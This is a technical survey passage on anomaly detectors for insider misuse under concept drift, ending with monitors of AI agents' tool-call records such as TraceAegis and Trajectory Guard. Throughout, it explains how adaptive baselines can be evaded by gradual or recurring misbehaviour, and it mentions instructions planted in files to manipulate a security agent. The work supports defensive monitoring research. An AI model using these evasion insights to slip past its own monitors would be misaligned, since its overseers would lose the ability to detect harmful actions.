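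Concept drift caused most of the false alarms, and four users accounted for 60% of them. One was user 10, whose later commands looked nothing like the training data. Updating the detector and comparing each user with the others reduced false alarms in general but did not fix user 10's, partly because user 10's new habits were common among the other users, so the detector classified the new blocks as somebody else's.

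### Choosing which commands to learn from

Lane and Brodley, who developed the sequence-matching method in the earlier table, had already studied how a baseline should follow such changes. Their 1998 paper, *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification*, used data from eight users over more than a year.

The detector stores the user's past sequences of ten commands as a baseline. It compares each new sequence with every stored one, position by position, and gives extra weight to adjacent matches, so six matches in a row score higher than six scattered ones. The new sequence's similarity is its highest score against any stored sequence. Because single values are noisy, the detector averages the last 80. It raises an alert when the average leaves a range set from about 1,000 commands assumed to be free of intruders. Detection can therefore take around 90 commands.

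To measure drift, Lane and Brodley fit a straight line to the similarity values over a window of 1,000 commands, using only those the detector accepted as normal. The sign of the slope $\hat\beta$ gives the direction of drift and its magnitude gives the speed. A negative slope means that the user is becoming less like the baseline. One of their methods moves both limits of the normal range by the slope at every step:

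$$t(i+1) = t(i) + \hat\beta(i).$$

With a slope of −0.002, both limits fall by 1 over 500 commands. In about 70% of tests, this method did at least as well as recalculating the limits from the whole baseline, both at accepting the user and at detecting others. Like other adaptive baselines, it would also adapt to misuse that developed slowly enough.

They also compared rules for choosing which accepted sequences to store. The detector could keep all of them, keep none, favour those close to the lower limit, or add new ones only while the slope was negative. Each test consisted of up to 15,000 of a user's own commands, followed by 1,000 from somebody else. The table shows two users' baselines after 15,000 commands, with user 4 as the intruder in both cases:

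| Baseline | Rule | Own commands accepted | User 4's commands flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 2 | Keep none (frozen) | 82.9% | 96.1% |
| User 2 | Add while the slope is negative | 96.5% | 26.2% |
| User 5 | Keep none (frozen) | 80.8% | 50.1% |
| User 5 | Add while the slope is negative | 57.9% | 73.1% |

For user 2, updating reduced false alarms but missed most of the intruder's commands. Lane and Brodley suggest that this user's behaviour overlapped with that of others, and that once the baseline included some of the intruder's commands, it accepted more of them. The intruder appeared only in the last 1,000 commands, so earlier contamination cannot be the cause. The results are also erratic, since with the same rule the detector flagged 24% of user 4's commands after 2,000 of user 2's own commands and 94% after 3,000.

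For user 5, updating had the opposite effect. The detector learned only from commands it had accepted, so it never learned habits outside its current range, which narrowed. Across all tests, the slope rule matched or beat the frozen baseline at accepting the user in 52% of comparisons, but did worse at detecting others in nearly 85%. No rule was best for everybody, and an organisation without labels could not tell whether a given user was more like user 2 or user 5.

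### A different user is not a harmful one

Each inserted block simulates a different person taking over the keyboard. The masqueraders in these experiments were ordinary users doing ordinary work, and the labels record only whose commands they were. An alert on a colleague who borrowed a terminal to print a paper would therefore count as a correct detection. If one of the 50 victims had stolen files during the recording, those blocks would be labelled normal, and any alert on them would count as a false alarm.

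Schonlau and colleagues defend the design as a worst case, since a real masquerader would probably behave more unusually than a colleague at work. This is plausible for an intruder who has to search an unfamiliar account, but Maxion and Townsend argue that a sensible intruder would need far fewer than 100 commands. On blocks of ten commands, their detector had 50.4% recall and a 2.1% false positive rate. *User identification through command history analysis* explicitly treats the task as identification, and reports high accuracy in identifying individuals among 25 to 97 candidates.

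Ben Salem and colleagues divide malicious insiders into masqueraders, who use someone else's account, and traitors, who misuse their own access. Stealing a password is easier than imitating its owner's habits, so baselines of user behaviour are a reasonable defence against masqueraders, but a traitor's habits already match the baseline. Maxion and Townsend give the example of Robert Hanssen, a spy in the FBI who allegedly used his legitimate access to search the agency's computers for information to sell.

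If a traitor's thefts involve the same commands as the traitor's daily work, the detector will flag them as often as it flags normal blocks. For the updated naive Bayes detector, that rate is 1.3%, and an alert would not change the odds of misuse. Some traitors change their behaviour, for example by copying far more files than they ever did before, and a detector might flag this. But these experiments contain no such cases, so the 61.5% recall for masqueraders does not estimate recall for insider misuse. To catch traitors, Ben Salem and colleagues suggest decoys, such as fake files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open.

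### What truncated commands leave out

Schonlau and colleagues did not collect arguments, for privacy reasons. Maxion notes that keeping only the command names also removes the options that modify a command and the symbols that link commands. A user who sent customer records to another machine would leave only `cd`, `gzip`, `scp` and `exit`, the same record as someone sending holiday photos. Lane and Brodley kept the options but dropped the file names, so their data would not distinguish these two cases either.

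The order of the Schonlau commands is also unreliable. Maxion and Townsend point out that the recording program logged each command when it ended, not when the user typed it, and mixed commands from different windows. This may have put methods that rely on order at a disadvantage, so the success of naive Bayes, which ignores order, is weak evidence that order is unimportant. Maxion and Townsend also suspected that command names alone are not enough to characterise a user, and *Masquerade detection using enriched command lines* tested whether truncating the commands to their names had limited the detectors.

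With fuller records, researchers can also look for suspicious commands instead of impostors. In *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT*, Liu and Buford (2023) used 90 days of sessions from over 15,000 users of a company's production systems. They trained a small language model on the commands and their arguments, then used four outlier detectors to score the model's numerical summary of each session and averaged the four scores. The average measures how unusual a session is compared with the sessions of all users.

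The researchers had no labels for real misuse, so the recall of their unsupervised detector is unknown. For a second, supervised detector, they labelled a session as suspicious if it contained enough different keywords from a list of commands that attackers use. The list includes `ping`, `curl` and `sudo`, which administrators use every day, so agreement with those labels is not evidence that a detector can recognise harm.

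## Experiments on streams whose normal behaviour changes

The command histories in the experiments above were finite, so a detector could go over them several times. A detector on a live log, which keeps growing, can store only part of the log, usually reads each record once, and has to score new records while it updates its baseline. Its designer has to decide what it should forget and which new records to exclude from the baseline. Forgetting lets the baseline follow concept drift. Excluding suspicious records keeps misbehaviour out of the baseline, but it also keeps out legitimate behaviour that looks odd at first.

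### A vote among models from different weeks

Parveen, McDaniel and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Insider Threat Detection Stream Mining Perspective*, cut the stream into chunks, such as a day or a week of records, and train one model on each chunk. They keep a fixed number of models, *K*, which together form an ensemble. When a new chunk arrives, they

1. train a new model on it, which makes *K* + 1 models,
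2. let every model vote on which records are anomalies,
3. flag the records that a majority of the votes flags, and
4. drop the weakest model.

In the version without labels, a model's vote loses weight as it ages. If the latest chunk has number $\ell$, the model from chunk $i$ has weight $\lambda^{\ell-i}$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the ensemble flags a record if

$$\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{models that flag it}} \lambda^{\ell-i}}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{all models}} \lambda^{\ell-i}} \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

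Suppose the models from weeks 1 and 3 flag a record and the model from week 7, the latest, does not. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the two older models have a combined weight of 0.53 + 0.66 = 1.19 against the latest model's 1, so the ensemble flags the record. With $\lambda = 0.8$, their combined weight is 0.67, so the ensemble does not flag it.

Parveen and colleagues have no labels to show which model made the most errors on the latest chunk, so they drop the model that disagreed with the majority most often. This protects the ensemble against a single bad week, but it can prevent the ensemble from adapting. Suppose that a company replaces its email tool, and that three older models flag the new tool while the newest model accepts it. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the older models have a combined weight of 2.44 against the newest model's 1. If most of the disputed records involve the new tool, the ensemble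 drops the newest model, and the same thing happens the next week. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the newest model outvotes all the older ones combined, however many there are. The ensemble then adapts at once, but it also accepts any misbehaviour that was common enough in the latest chunk for the newest model to learn it.

### The version that needs labels

The first kind of model that Parveen and colleagues tried is the one-class support vector machine. It maps the training records to points in a space with many dimensions and looks for the flat boundary that separates them from the origin by the widest margin. For a new record $x$ it computes

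$$f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ describe the boundary, and flags the record if the result is negative. The model needs only normal records for training. Parveen and colleagues nevertheless call this version supervised, because they used labels to drop the weakest model and to tune the settings for the best F1.

The ensemble was tested on system calls that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recorded in 1998 for intrusion detection research. The test included only calls that users had initiated, such as logging in, changing a password or running a program. Each record includes the time of day, the user, the machine, the command and part of the file path. With a new model every day, the ensemble flagged 9 of 10 anomalies and 24% of 58,136 normal records. A single model trained once and never updated also flagged 9 of 10 anomalies, but it flagged 42% of normal records.

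Updating therefore removed over 10,000 false alarms without lowering measured recall, though with only ten anomalies a modest drop could have gone unnoticed. Even then, only about one alert in 1,530 was real. In a separate test, the researchers split the records at random into training and test halves, and a single model had a false positive rate of 13%. Drift may explain some of the gap between 13% and 42%, since a random split includes every week in the training data. The model in the random test may also have had more training data.

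The improvement from updating also depends on an analyst labelling each day's records correctly before the next update, and an analyst who did that would already have found the misbehaviour.

### The version that looks for near copies

Parveen, Evans and colleagues, in *Insider Threat Detection using Stream Mining and Graph Mining*, had earlier built the ensemble from models that need no labels. They turn each record into a small graph that links the call to its path, arguments, return value, user and terminal. The model then looks for the pattern $S$ that best compresses the whole graph $G$, which is the one that minimises

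$$L(S,G) = DL(G \mid S) + DL(S).$$

$DL(S)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the pattern, and $DL(G \mid S)$ is the number needed to describe the graph after replacing each copy of the pattern with a single node. Replacing a common pattern saves many bits, so the best patterns describe routine behaviour.

The model looks for records that almost match a routine pattern, on the theory that an insider copies legitimate work except for a few details. It uses separate searches for changed, added and missing parts. For example, if a user always runs the mail program from the same terminal, the same command from another terminal is a near match with one changed part. The searches are not designed to find records that resemble no routine.

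On about 62,000 records from the Lincoln data, a single model found all nine anomalies and raised 920 false alarms. An ensemble of three models also found all nine and raised 188 false alarms, and an ensemble of nine raised 150. Most of the reduction came from adding the second and third models. Precision rose from 1% with a single model to about 6% with nine.

The timing of the false alarms is less encouraging, because they rose in the sixth week, when all the misbehaviour took place. Parveen and colleagues attribute the rise to the models learning the new behaviour, which means the detector was adapting to the misbehaviour it was meant to catch.

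The later paper compares the two versions on the records of one user who misbehaved:

| Version | Anomalies flagged | Normal records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machines, with labels | 12 of 12 | 55 of 177 (31%) |
| Graph patterns, without labels | 7 of 12 (58%) | 95 of 177 (54%) |

The graph version flagged this user's anomalies barely more often than the user's normal records. This can be consistent with only 150 false alarms across all users if most of those alarms concerned the few users who misbehaved. Such false alarms do less damage than alarms about innocent people, because they at least point the reviewer to the right person. But the two papers used different settings, and Parveen and colleagues do not say how the false alarms were distributed across users.

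In a test on another user, giving older models less weight ($\lambda = 0.9$) made no difference with two or three models. With four, it reduced false alarms from 124 to 85, and the ensemble still caught all 14 anomalies.

### Insiders in a simulated company

The Lincoln data were made for intrusion research, and organisations rarely share records of real insiders because those records contain private messages and trade secrets. Many researchers therefore use synthetic logs from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University. The logs cover logons, emails, web visits, copied files and removable drives at an invented company. The designers added insiders who each follow one of five scenarios.

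Tuor and colleagues tested their neural networks on these data. Haidar and Gaber explain in *Data Stream Clustering for Real-time Anomaly Detection* how the networks suit a stream. One network trains on each record only once. The other is recurrent and keeps a separate running summary for each user. It uses the same weights for all users, so it can apply what it has learned from existing employees to a new one.

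Haidar and Gaber built a streaming detector, E-RAIDS, and tested it on three groups of employees from a release of the CERT data that covers 2,000 employees over 18 months. Each record summarises a whole group's activity over four hours, such as how often its members logged on after hours or emailed outsiders. The detector collects a window of 50 to 200 records and marks a record as an outlier if fewer than *k* others lie within a distance *r* of it. It does this 17 times, once with all the features and 16 times with a random pair of them, because a record may be unusual in only two features. An outlier counts towards an alarm only if it is still an outlier in the next window.

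This last rule helps to separate drift from misbehaviour. A new habit keeps producing similar records, so its early examples acquire neighbours and stop being outliers, while an isolated act remains an outlier. But misbehaviour that recurs often enough acquires neighbours too. Haidar and Gaber set *k* to between 50 and 70, and in the three groups an insider accounts for an average of only 11 to 23 malicious records. An insider who kept going for longer might have escaped detection.

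The best results for each group were:

| Group | Insiders | Insiders caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production line workers (300) | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Sales staff (298) | 22 | 20 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A third group (80) | 12 | 10 | 9 | 0.65 |

These numbers look far better than any others in this field, mostly because of the way Haidar and Gaber count false alarms. An alarm covers a whole window, which at 150 records is 25 days, and it counts as false only if every outlier in it is innocent, so one malicious record among a hundred innocent ones makes it correct. Each insider misbehaves for one to four months, so few windows contain no malicious activity. A second version of E-RAIDS, with a different outlier detector, raised an alarm in every window after its training period. It still had only two false alarms among the production line workers and an F1 of 0.91. Since constant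 alarms can score 0.91 on this measure, a score of 0.94 is not evidence of good detection.

An alarm also shows only that somebody in a group of 300 did something odd during the past few weeks, not who it was. Haidar and Gaber chose the settings that gave the best results on the labelled data, from 60 combinations for the version in the table. They found no evident pattern in how the settings affected F1, so an organisation without labels would have no way to choose them.

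Detection was also slow. In *Outlier Detection in Random Subspaces over Data Streams*, Haidar and Gaber tested an earlier version on one of the simulated insiders in the CERT data, who copied files to a USB drive. The insider was active from record 922 to record 1,323 of 3,000. With windows of 100 records, the first alarm came at record 1,100. Each record covers four hours, so this was about a month after the insider started. More alarms came after record 1,500, about a month after the insider had stopped, because records that had seemed normal later became outliers.

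Synthetic data limit what any of these experiments can show. A program generated the employees' ordinary days, so their habits change only in ways its programmers thought of, and the false alarm rate measures how well a detector handles those changes. Real employees' habits also change for other reasons, such as parental leave or a broken arm that makes them dictate their emails. Recall is similarly limited to the five scenarios. Haidar and Gaber's features include visits to job sites and to WikiLeaks, which would make detection much easier if insiders in the scenarios visit them. Insiders are also far too common, at 6% to 15% of the employees in the three groups, so precision on these data is a poor guide to precision in a real company. However, we know for certain who misbehaved and when in the CERT data, and a detector that fails on them is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

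### Forgetting on schedule

Tan, Ting and Liu proposed half-space trees in 2011. A half-space tree divides the space of possible records into regions before it has seen any data. It picks a random feature and cuts that feature's range in half, then does the same within each half, down to a fixed depth. The detector uses many trees, each with different random cuts. The cuts never change, and the detector learns only by counting how many records fall into each region.

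Each region has two counters. The first holds the count from the previous window and serves as the baseline, and the second counts the current window. If a new record falls into a region that $k$ cuts have produced, and the first counter there stands at $m$, the tree gives the record a score of

$$m \times 2^k.$$

The factor $2^k$ corrects for the size of the region, which each cut halves. Unlike with the other scores so far, a low total over all trees means that the record is unusual. When the window is full, the second counter's value replaces the first's, and the second counter starts again from zero.

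Suppose a window has 250 sessions and five cuts produce each of the 32 regions. Sessions spread evenly over the regions would each score about 250, and a session in a region that was empty in the previous window scores 0. If an agent starts sending files to a stranger and these sessions fall into such an empty region, they all score 0 for the rest of the window. But if 25 of them occur in that window, similar sessions in the next window score 25 × 32 = 800, and the detector rates the thefts as more normal than average.

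The method cannot keep misbehaviour out of the baseline, so it relies entirely on misbehaviour being rare. Its memory is also short, so a monthly activity looks new every time if the window covers a week.

### Remembering only what looks normal

*MemStream* adds a test that a record must pass before the detector learns from it. Bhatia, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *MemStream*, first train a neural network on a small sample of normal data to turn each record into a list of numbers, its encoding. The detector stores the encodings of $N$ normal records. It compares a new record with the $K$ closest encodings in this memory, at distances $R_1 \le \dots \le R_K$, and computes

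$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\gamma^{\,i-1}R_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\gamma^{\,i-1}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, only the closest encoding counts, and with $\gamma = 1$, all $K$ count equally. If the score is below a limit $\beta$, the new encoding replaces the oldest one in the memory; otherwise the memory doesn't change.

The limit keeps sudden misbehaviour out of the memory, but not gradual misbehaviour. Suppose the memory holds daily counts of 98, 100 and 103 tool calls, with $\gamma = 0$ and $\beta = 10$. A jump to 150 calls is 47 away from the closest stored count, so the detector does not add it to the memory. If the count stays at 150, the detector will keep excluding it, even if the agent has simply been given more work. But an agent that makes 110 calls, then 118, then 127 is never more than 9 away from a stored count. After three days, the memory holds only the new counts, and the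 agent's count can keep rising in the same way. The detector can learn a sudden legitimate change only if $\beta$ is large enough, and it will then also learn sudden misbehaviour of the same size.

Bhatia and colleagues also derive an upper limit for the size of the memory. If the centre of normal behaviour moves by at least $\alpha$ with each record, and records scatter around it with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ features, the memory should hold fewer than

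$$\frac{2\sigma\sqrt{d(1+\epsilon)}}{\alpha}$$

records, where $\epsilon$ is a small margin. A larger memory would still contain behaviour that is no longer normal and would accept anomalies that resemble it. With 100 features, a drift of a tenth of a standard deviation per record and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit is about 245. To use this formula, an operator has to know how fast normal behaviour is changing.

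They tested MemStream against 11 other streaming detectors, including half-space trees. Four of the collections are records of network traffic with attacks. A fifth is a synthetic signal that rises and oscillates, with random disturbances as anomalies. The table gives the AUROC:

| Collection | Half-space trees | MemStream |
|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP99 | 0.912 | 0.980 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.845 | 0.978 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.769 | 0.972 |
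| CICIDS-DoS | 0.707 | 0.938 |
| Synthetic signal with drift | 0.800 | 0.955 |

The comparison favours MemStream, because Bhatia and colleagues searched for its best memory size and $\beta$ on each collection but ran the other detectors with the settings from their original papers. Memory size made a large difference on KDDCUP99, where MemStream's AUROC was 0.980 with a memory of 256 records and 0.811 with 1,024.

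Adaptation to drift explains only part of the result. With a memory that never changed, MemStream still had an AUROC of 0.938 on KDDCUP99, higher than that of half-space trees, which do update. Three stricter values of $\beta$ also gave 0.938, presumably because almost no new records entered the memory. On NSL-KDD, performance kept improving up to the largest memory tested, 16,384 records, where the AUROC was 0.991. If old records had been misleading, the largest memory should have done worse, so NSL-KDD seems to contain little drift of the kind that makes forgetting useful.

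Bhatia and colleagues tested what happens when an anomaly enters the memory by placing one there at the start. When $\beta$ was set too high, similar anomalies could then enter too. In that case, the AUROC on NSL-KDD was 0.771 when only the closest encoding counted and 0.888 when the three closest counted equally. Counting several neighbours helps because a new anomaly may be close to one bad record but is still far from the good ones. With a suitable $\beta$, the AUROC was at least 0.933. On KDDCUP99 without a planted anomaly, however, counting several neighbours lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to about 0.94. The results in the table all use $\gamma = 0$, which counts only the closest encoding.

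### Telling drift from a run of anomalies

A detector that does not learn from unusual records needs a way to detect when such records have become normal. Li and colleagues proposed two tests for this that run side by side.

Their detector is a neural network that compresses each record and reconstructs it. It flags a record if its reconstruction error exceeds the mean error on recent normal-looking records by more than two standard deviations. It keeps flagged and unflagged records in separate windows.

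The first test uses the unflagged records. For each number in the compressed form, it compares the recent distribution with an older one using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A p-value below 0.01 triggers a warning, and one below 0.001 triggers a drift alarm. A warning expires if no drift alarm follows within 100 records.

This test fails when normal behaviour changes so much that the detector flags all of it, which is when the test is most needed. No new records then reach the window of unflagged ones, so the test has nothing to compare. In one experiment with two changes, the first test, used alone, missed the second change for this reason, and the detector's performance fell to zero.

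The second test therefore measures how far the last 50 flagged records are from a reference set of known anomalies. If they are far away, the detector treats them as normal records from after a change and trains a new network on them.

The weakness of this rule is that a new kind of attack is also far from the known anomalies. Fifty such records in the window could cause the detector to treat the attack as a change in normal behaviour and learn it as the new baseline. The rule is safe only if future misbehaviour resembles past misbehaviour, in which case there is less need for anomaly detection. The method also needs a reference set of example anomalies to start with, and Li and colleagues calculated the distance limit in advance, although they call the method unsupervised.

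They tested it on six streams in which they knew the position of every change and anomaly. Three were simple geometric problems with two features. In one of these, the definition of normal changed at records 5,000 and 10,000, and runs of 100 anomalies began at records 2,000, 7,000 and 12,000. A fourth stream simulated the vibration of a machine. The other two were real records of card payments and chip manufacturing, with artificial drift added. Halfway through the card payments, for example, they multiplied every feature of the normal records by 0.1.

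The measure was the geometric mean of recall and the share of normal records that the detector did not flag. The dual-drift detector stayed above 0.7 on all six streams and always ranked in the top two of the five methods. A value of 0.7 can mean a recall of 70% with a false positive rate of 30%, so these results are good relative to the other methods but not good enough for a security team. A detector that never adapted also did well on some streams, which suggests that some of the artificial changes did little harm.

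Li and colleagues made the task easier by allowing no anomalies for up to 1,000 records after each change. Everything the detector flags during this period is a false alarm, so retraining on the flagged records is always right. The experiment therefore excludes attacks that happen soon after a change, such as in the days after an office move or a software update.

### Learning from novelty that has no link to the outside

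*METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) decides what a detector may learn by checking whether an odd event has any connection with the outside world. It does this with a provenance graph, which shows where data came from. The graph's nodes are programs, files and network connections, and each event, such as a program reading a file, is a link between two nodes.

Every network connection starts with a suspicion of 1, and every program and file with 0. Suspicion passes along with the data and is multiplied by a constant factor below 1 at each step. If the factor is 0.9, a browser that receives data from the network has a suspicion of 0.9, a file that it writes has 0.81, and a program that reads the file has 0.73.

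For every window of 15 minutes, METANOIA goes through four steps:

1. A neural network tries to predict the type of each event from the history and surroundings of the two nodes. Nodes involved in events that it predicts badly count as anomalous.
2. Anomalous nodes with little suspicion count as harmless novelty. The system updates its network only when it finds some of these, and it also links later events to them so that the network does not forget them.
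3. Anomalous nodes with high suspicion go to a second check, which scores the chains of events that connect them. A chain scores higher if it is long, irregular and passes through many different nodes.
4. The system raises an alert for nodes on high-scoring chains. It discards the other suspicious nodes and does not keep them as examples of harmless novelty.

The second step assumes that attackers come from outside. An employee who copies customer records from one disk to another may be doing something new without using the network, and METANOIA would treat this as harmless new behaviour and learn from it. The update also appears to use all the records in the window, so an attack in the same window as a harmless new program might still enter the model's training data.

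Ying and colleagues tested the system on records from exercises organised by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Attack teams broke into computers that were also handling ordinary web browsing, email and logins. There are six recordings of 142 to 247 hours, and attacks take up 0.8% of the time on average. The main baseline is KAIROS, an earlier detector that learns from a training period and then stays fixed:

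| Recording | KAIROS: attack windows caught | KAIROS: false alarms | METANOIA: attack windows caught | METANOIA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3-CADETS | 7 of 9 | 9 | 11 of 11 | 4 |
| E3-ClearScope | 0 of 3 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 6 |
| E3-THEIA | 7 of 9 | 6 | 9 of 9 | 3 |
| E5-CADETS | 6 of 6 | 10 | 6 of 6 | 9 |
| E5-ClearScope | 3 of 3 | 18 | 3 of 3 | 13 |
| E5-THEIA | 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 5 |
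| Total | 24 of 32 | 44 | 33 of 34 | 40 |

(The published counts for E3-CADETS imply nine attack windows for one system and eleven for the other. The text of the paper gives nine.)

Ying and colleagues present METANOIA as a way to reduce the false alarms that drift causes, and report that it improves precision by 30%. This is a relative gain, from an average of 0.33 to 0.43, and the totals show that most of it comes from catching more attacks. False alarms fell only from 44 to 40, and rose on two recordings. They also report precision gains of 54% when a detector classifies whole graphs and 29% when it classifies single nodes.

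The recordings contain at most about 4,900 windows of 15 minutes, so 40 false alarms mean a false positive rate of at least 0.8%. If 20 windows in a million contained an attack, at most about one alert in 400 would be real, even if the detector caught every attack.

### Artificial drift and recorded drift

These experiments differ in how much the researchers knew about the changes in their data:

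| Experiment | Source of the changes in normal behaviour | Known dates |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Formulas, or real records multiplied by a constant | Changes and anomalies |
| Bhatia and colleagues, synthetic signals | Formulas | Changes and anomalies |
| Haidar and Gaber | A simulated company | Misbehaviour |
| Parveen and colleagues | Activity recorded in 1998 | Misbehaviour |
| Ying and colleagues | Activity recorded during exercises | Attacks |

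Artificial drift lets researchers see whether a detector notices a change and how long it takes to recover. Li and colleagues could tell that one of their tests missed the second change only because they knew when that change occurred. Bhatia and colleagues show that MemStream's scores jump when a synthetic signal changes its frequency or mean, then decline as the memory fills with new records. Researchers can count such a decline as a success only if they know the change was harmless, because the same decline after an attack would mean the detector had come to treat the attack as normal.

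The drawback of artificial drift is that the researchers decide what it looks like. Multiplying every feature by the same number on a single day does not resemble the change that occurs when a team slowly takes up a new tool while one member refuses to. Artificial changes also tend to be large and far apart, because small ones that overlap would be hard to score.

Recorded activity contains real changes, but nobody labelled them. When an updated ensemble raises fewer false alarms on the Lincoln data than a fixed model, it may have adapted to a change, or it may only have filled gaps in a baseline that was too small. METANOIA differs from KAIROS in its second check and suspicion scores as well as its updates, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of learning over time. The recordings are also short, and ten days of exercises can include a new program or two but not a reorganisation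 or a change of season.

Researchers could combine the strengths of both designs by planting the same misbehaviour in long real records that contain a few changes with known dates, such as software updates. They would plant it before, during and long after each change. None of the results above includes a separate recall figure for misbehaviour that begins during a change, when an adaptive detector is most likely to learn it as normal.

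## Experiments on AI agents' tool-call records

AI agents leave much shorter records than programs do. A typical run in Warrender and colleagues' experiments had around a thousand system calls. In *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), an agent that directs patients to hospital departments needed fewer than five tool calls for an average task. Stide uses windows of six calls, so it could not form a single window from such a session.

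But each call can contain free text, and there are many more kinds of call. ATBench, a collection of about 1,000 agent sessions, covers 2,084 tools, and its median session has two or three calls. A detector trained on these sessions will keep encountering tools that were not in its training data. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard many agents use for their tools, each tool has a published name, description and input format, so a gateway between the agent and its tools can log every call in the same form.

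A language model chooses the tools, so the same request can lead to different sequences of calls, as Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. The task also changes from one session to the next, so a new sequence may only reflect a new kind of request. When several agents share a task, the fault may lie in how they work together, so *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) monitors the whole system as well as each agent.

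### Rules learned from normal sessions

TraceAegis builds its baseline from records of normal tasks. It uses only the order of the calls and each call's name, input and output, all of which a gateway can log. It does not need the agent's instructions or reasoning.

The hospital agent first gets a list of valid symptom keywords, then asks which departments the patient should visit, then fetches a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and anxiety, it may contact orthopaedics before psychiatry or the other way round. TraceAegis allows for this variation in three steps:

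1. It gives each tool a level, based on how early the tool appears in normal traces. Tools that occur in either order, such as the checklists of two departments, share a level.
2. It splits each trace into units with one tool from each level. A trace that goes from keywords to departments to orthopaedics to psychiatry becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry.
3. A language model summarises all the units that have the same sequence of tools as one rule. If patients with knee pain and patients with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule lists both symptoms as conditions for that visit.

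TraceAegis flags a new trace if it contains a unit that never occurred in the normal traces. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares the trace with the rules, and TraceAegis flags it if the conditions do not match. For example, it flags a trace in which a patient reports foot pain and the agent fetches the ear, nose and throat checklist. TraceAegis gives only a yes or a no, so an operator who gets too many alerts cannot reduce them by raising a threshold.

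By design, new traces can add relationships between tools but never remove them. An attack that gets into the training data therefore stays there, as does a procedure the hospital has since abandoned.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the hospital agent and on one that submits purchase requests for a car maker. They collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Half of the abnormal traces contain new sequences, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half follow a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The published scores imply that 300 of the normal traces were in the test, and give these rates when the language model is DeepSeek-V3:

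| Detector | Recall, hospital | False positive rate, hospital | Recall, purchasing | False positive rate, purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 77.7% | 5.0% | 75.7% | 4.0% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 7.0% |

The learned rules clearly improved recall, but they did not always reduce false alarms. Results also depended on the language model. TraceAegis's false positive rate ranged from 1% to 36% across the other four models that Liu and colleagues tried. Without splitting the traces into units, the detector mixed up the rules for different departments and flagged almost half of the normal hospital traces.

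TraceAegis was also tested at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The company's testers planted instructions in files that the agent would read. In one case, the agent wrote its report before checking its findings, reversing the usual order. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, or 94.3%. This figure is recall, although the paper calls it accuracy, and the paper gives no count of false alarms for this test.

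All three agents follow a largely fixed procedure, which suits TraceAegis because it learns the order of steps. A general assistant that plans its own steps for each task would produce many new sequences, and TraceAegis would flag them all.

### Checking a plan against its task

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network to check whether an agent's steps suit its task and whether they make sense as a sequence. The training data are 5,752 sequences without known faults. Some sequences describe the steps in plain English, such as "Check roaming charges", and others list tool calls.

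A standard language model first turns the task and each step into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. One part of the network condenses the task into 128 numbers, $t$. A recurrent part reads the steps in order, condenses them into another 128 numbers, $s$, and then tries to reconstruct the steps from $s$. Training minimises

$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(t,s)-d(t,s')+1\bigr) + 0.5\,E,$$

where $d$ is a distance, $s'$ represents the steps of a different task, and $E$ is the reconstruction error. Suppose the right steps are at a distance of 0.4 from the task and the wrong ones at 1.1. The first term is then 0.3, and training pushes the wrong steps further away until the gap reaches 1. The second term teaches the network which steps usually go together. Both terms matter, since F1 on the validation data was 0.82 with the first alone, 0.75 with the second alone and 0.92 with both.

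Advani trained only on good sequences but needed bad ones to set the threshold. Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good sequences, then chose the threshold with the best F1 on the resulting data. An organisation could do the same without its own labels, but its threshold would be tuned to the faults GPT-5 generates.

The main test contained 1,000 good sequences and 836 that GPT-5 had altered in the same way. F1 was 0.88 for the plain-English steps and 0.94 for the tool calls. Overall recall was 91%, and the published precision implies a false positive rate of about 5%. Inserting steps makes a sequence longer, which may have helped the detector. A real attack could replace a step or change an argument instead.

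Three standard detectors did much worse. They used the average of all the steps, and one odd step out of ten has little effect on that average. A variational autoencoder, another network that learns to reconstruct its input, had an F1 of 0.69, a one-class support vector machine had 0.55 and an isolation forest had 0.53. Flagging every sequence in this test would have given an F1 of 0.63.

Advani also reports a recall of 86% on 3,802 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% on 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of faults in multi-agent systems. These tests included no normal sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The sessions came from different agents than the training data, and the detector might have flagged normal sessions from those agents just as often.

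Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed. It takes 32 milliseconds per session on a GPU, while the three reviewing models that Advani called over the internet took 556 to 734 milliseconds. It is therefore 17 times as fast as the fastest of them on a GPU, but only about 3.5 times as fast on an ordinary processor, where it takes 161 milliseconds. It was no more accurate than the best reviewing model. On the altered sequences, Gemini Flash 1.5 had an F1 of 0.95, GPT-4o mini 0.92 and DeepSeek 0.85.

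Speed matters most when a detector has to approve each action before the agent takes it, and less when it reviews finished sessions. At 0.6 seconds per session, a reviewing model could process the million sessions of the earlier example in a week, even one at a time. The cost of a million calls to a language model may be a better reason than speed to use a small network.

### Failures that raise no error

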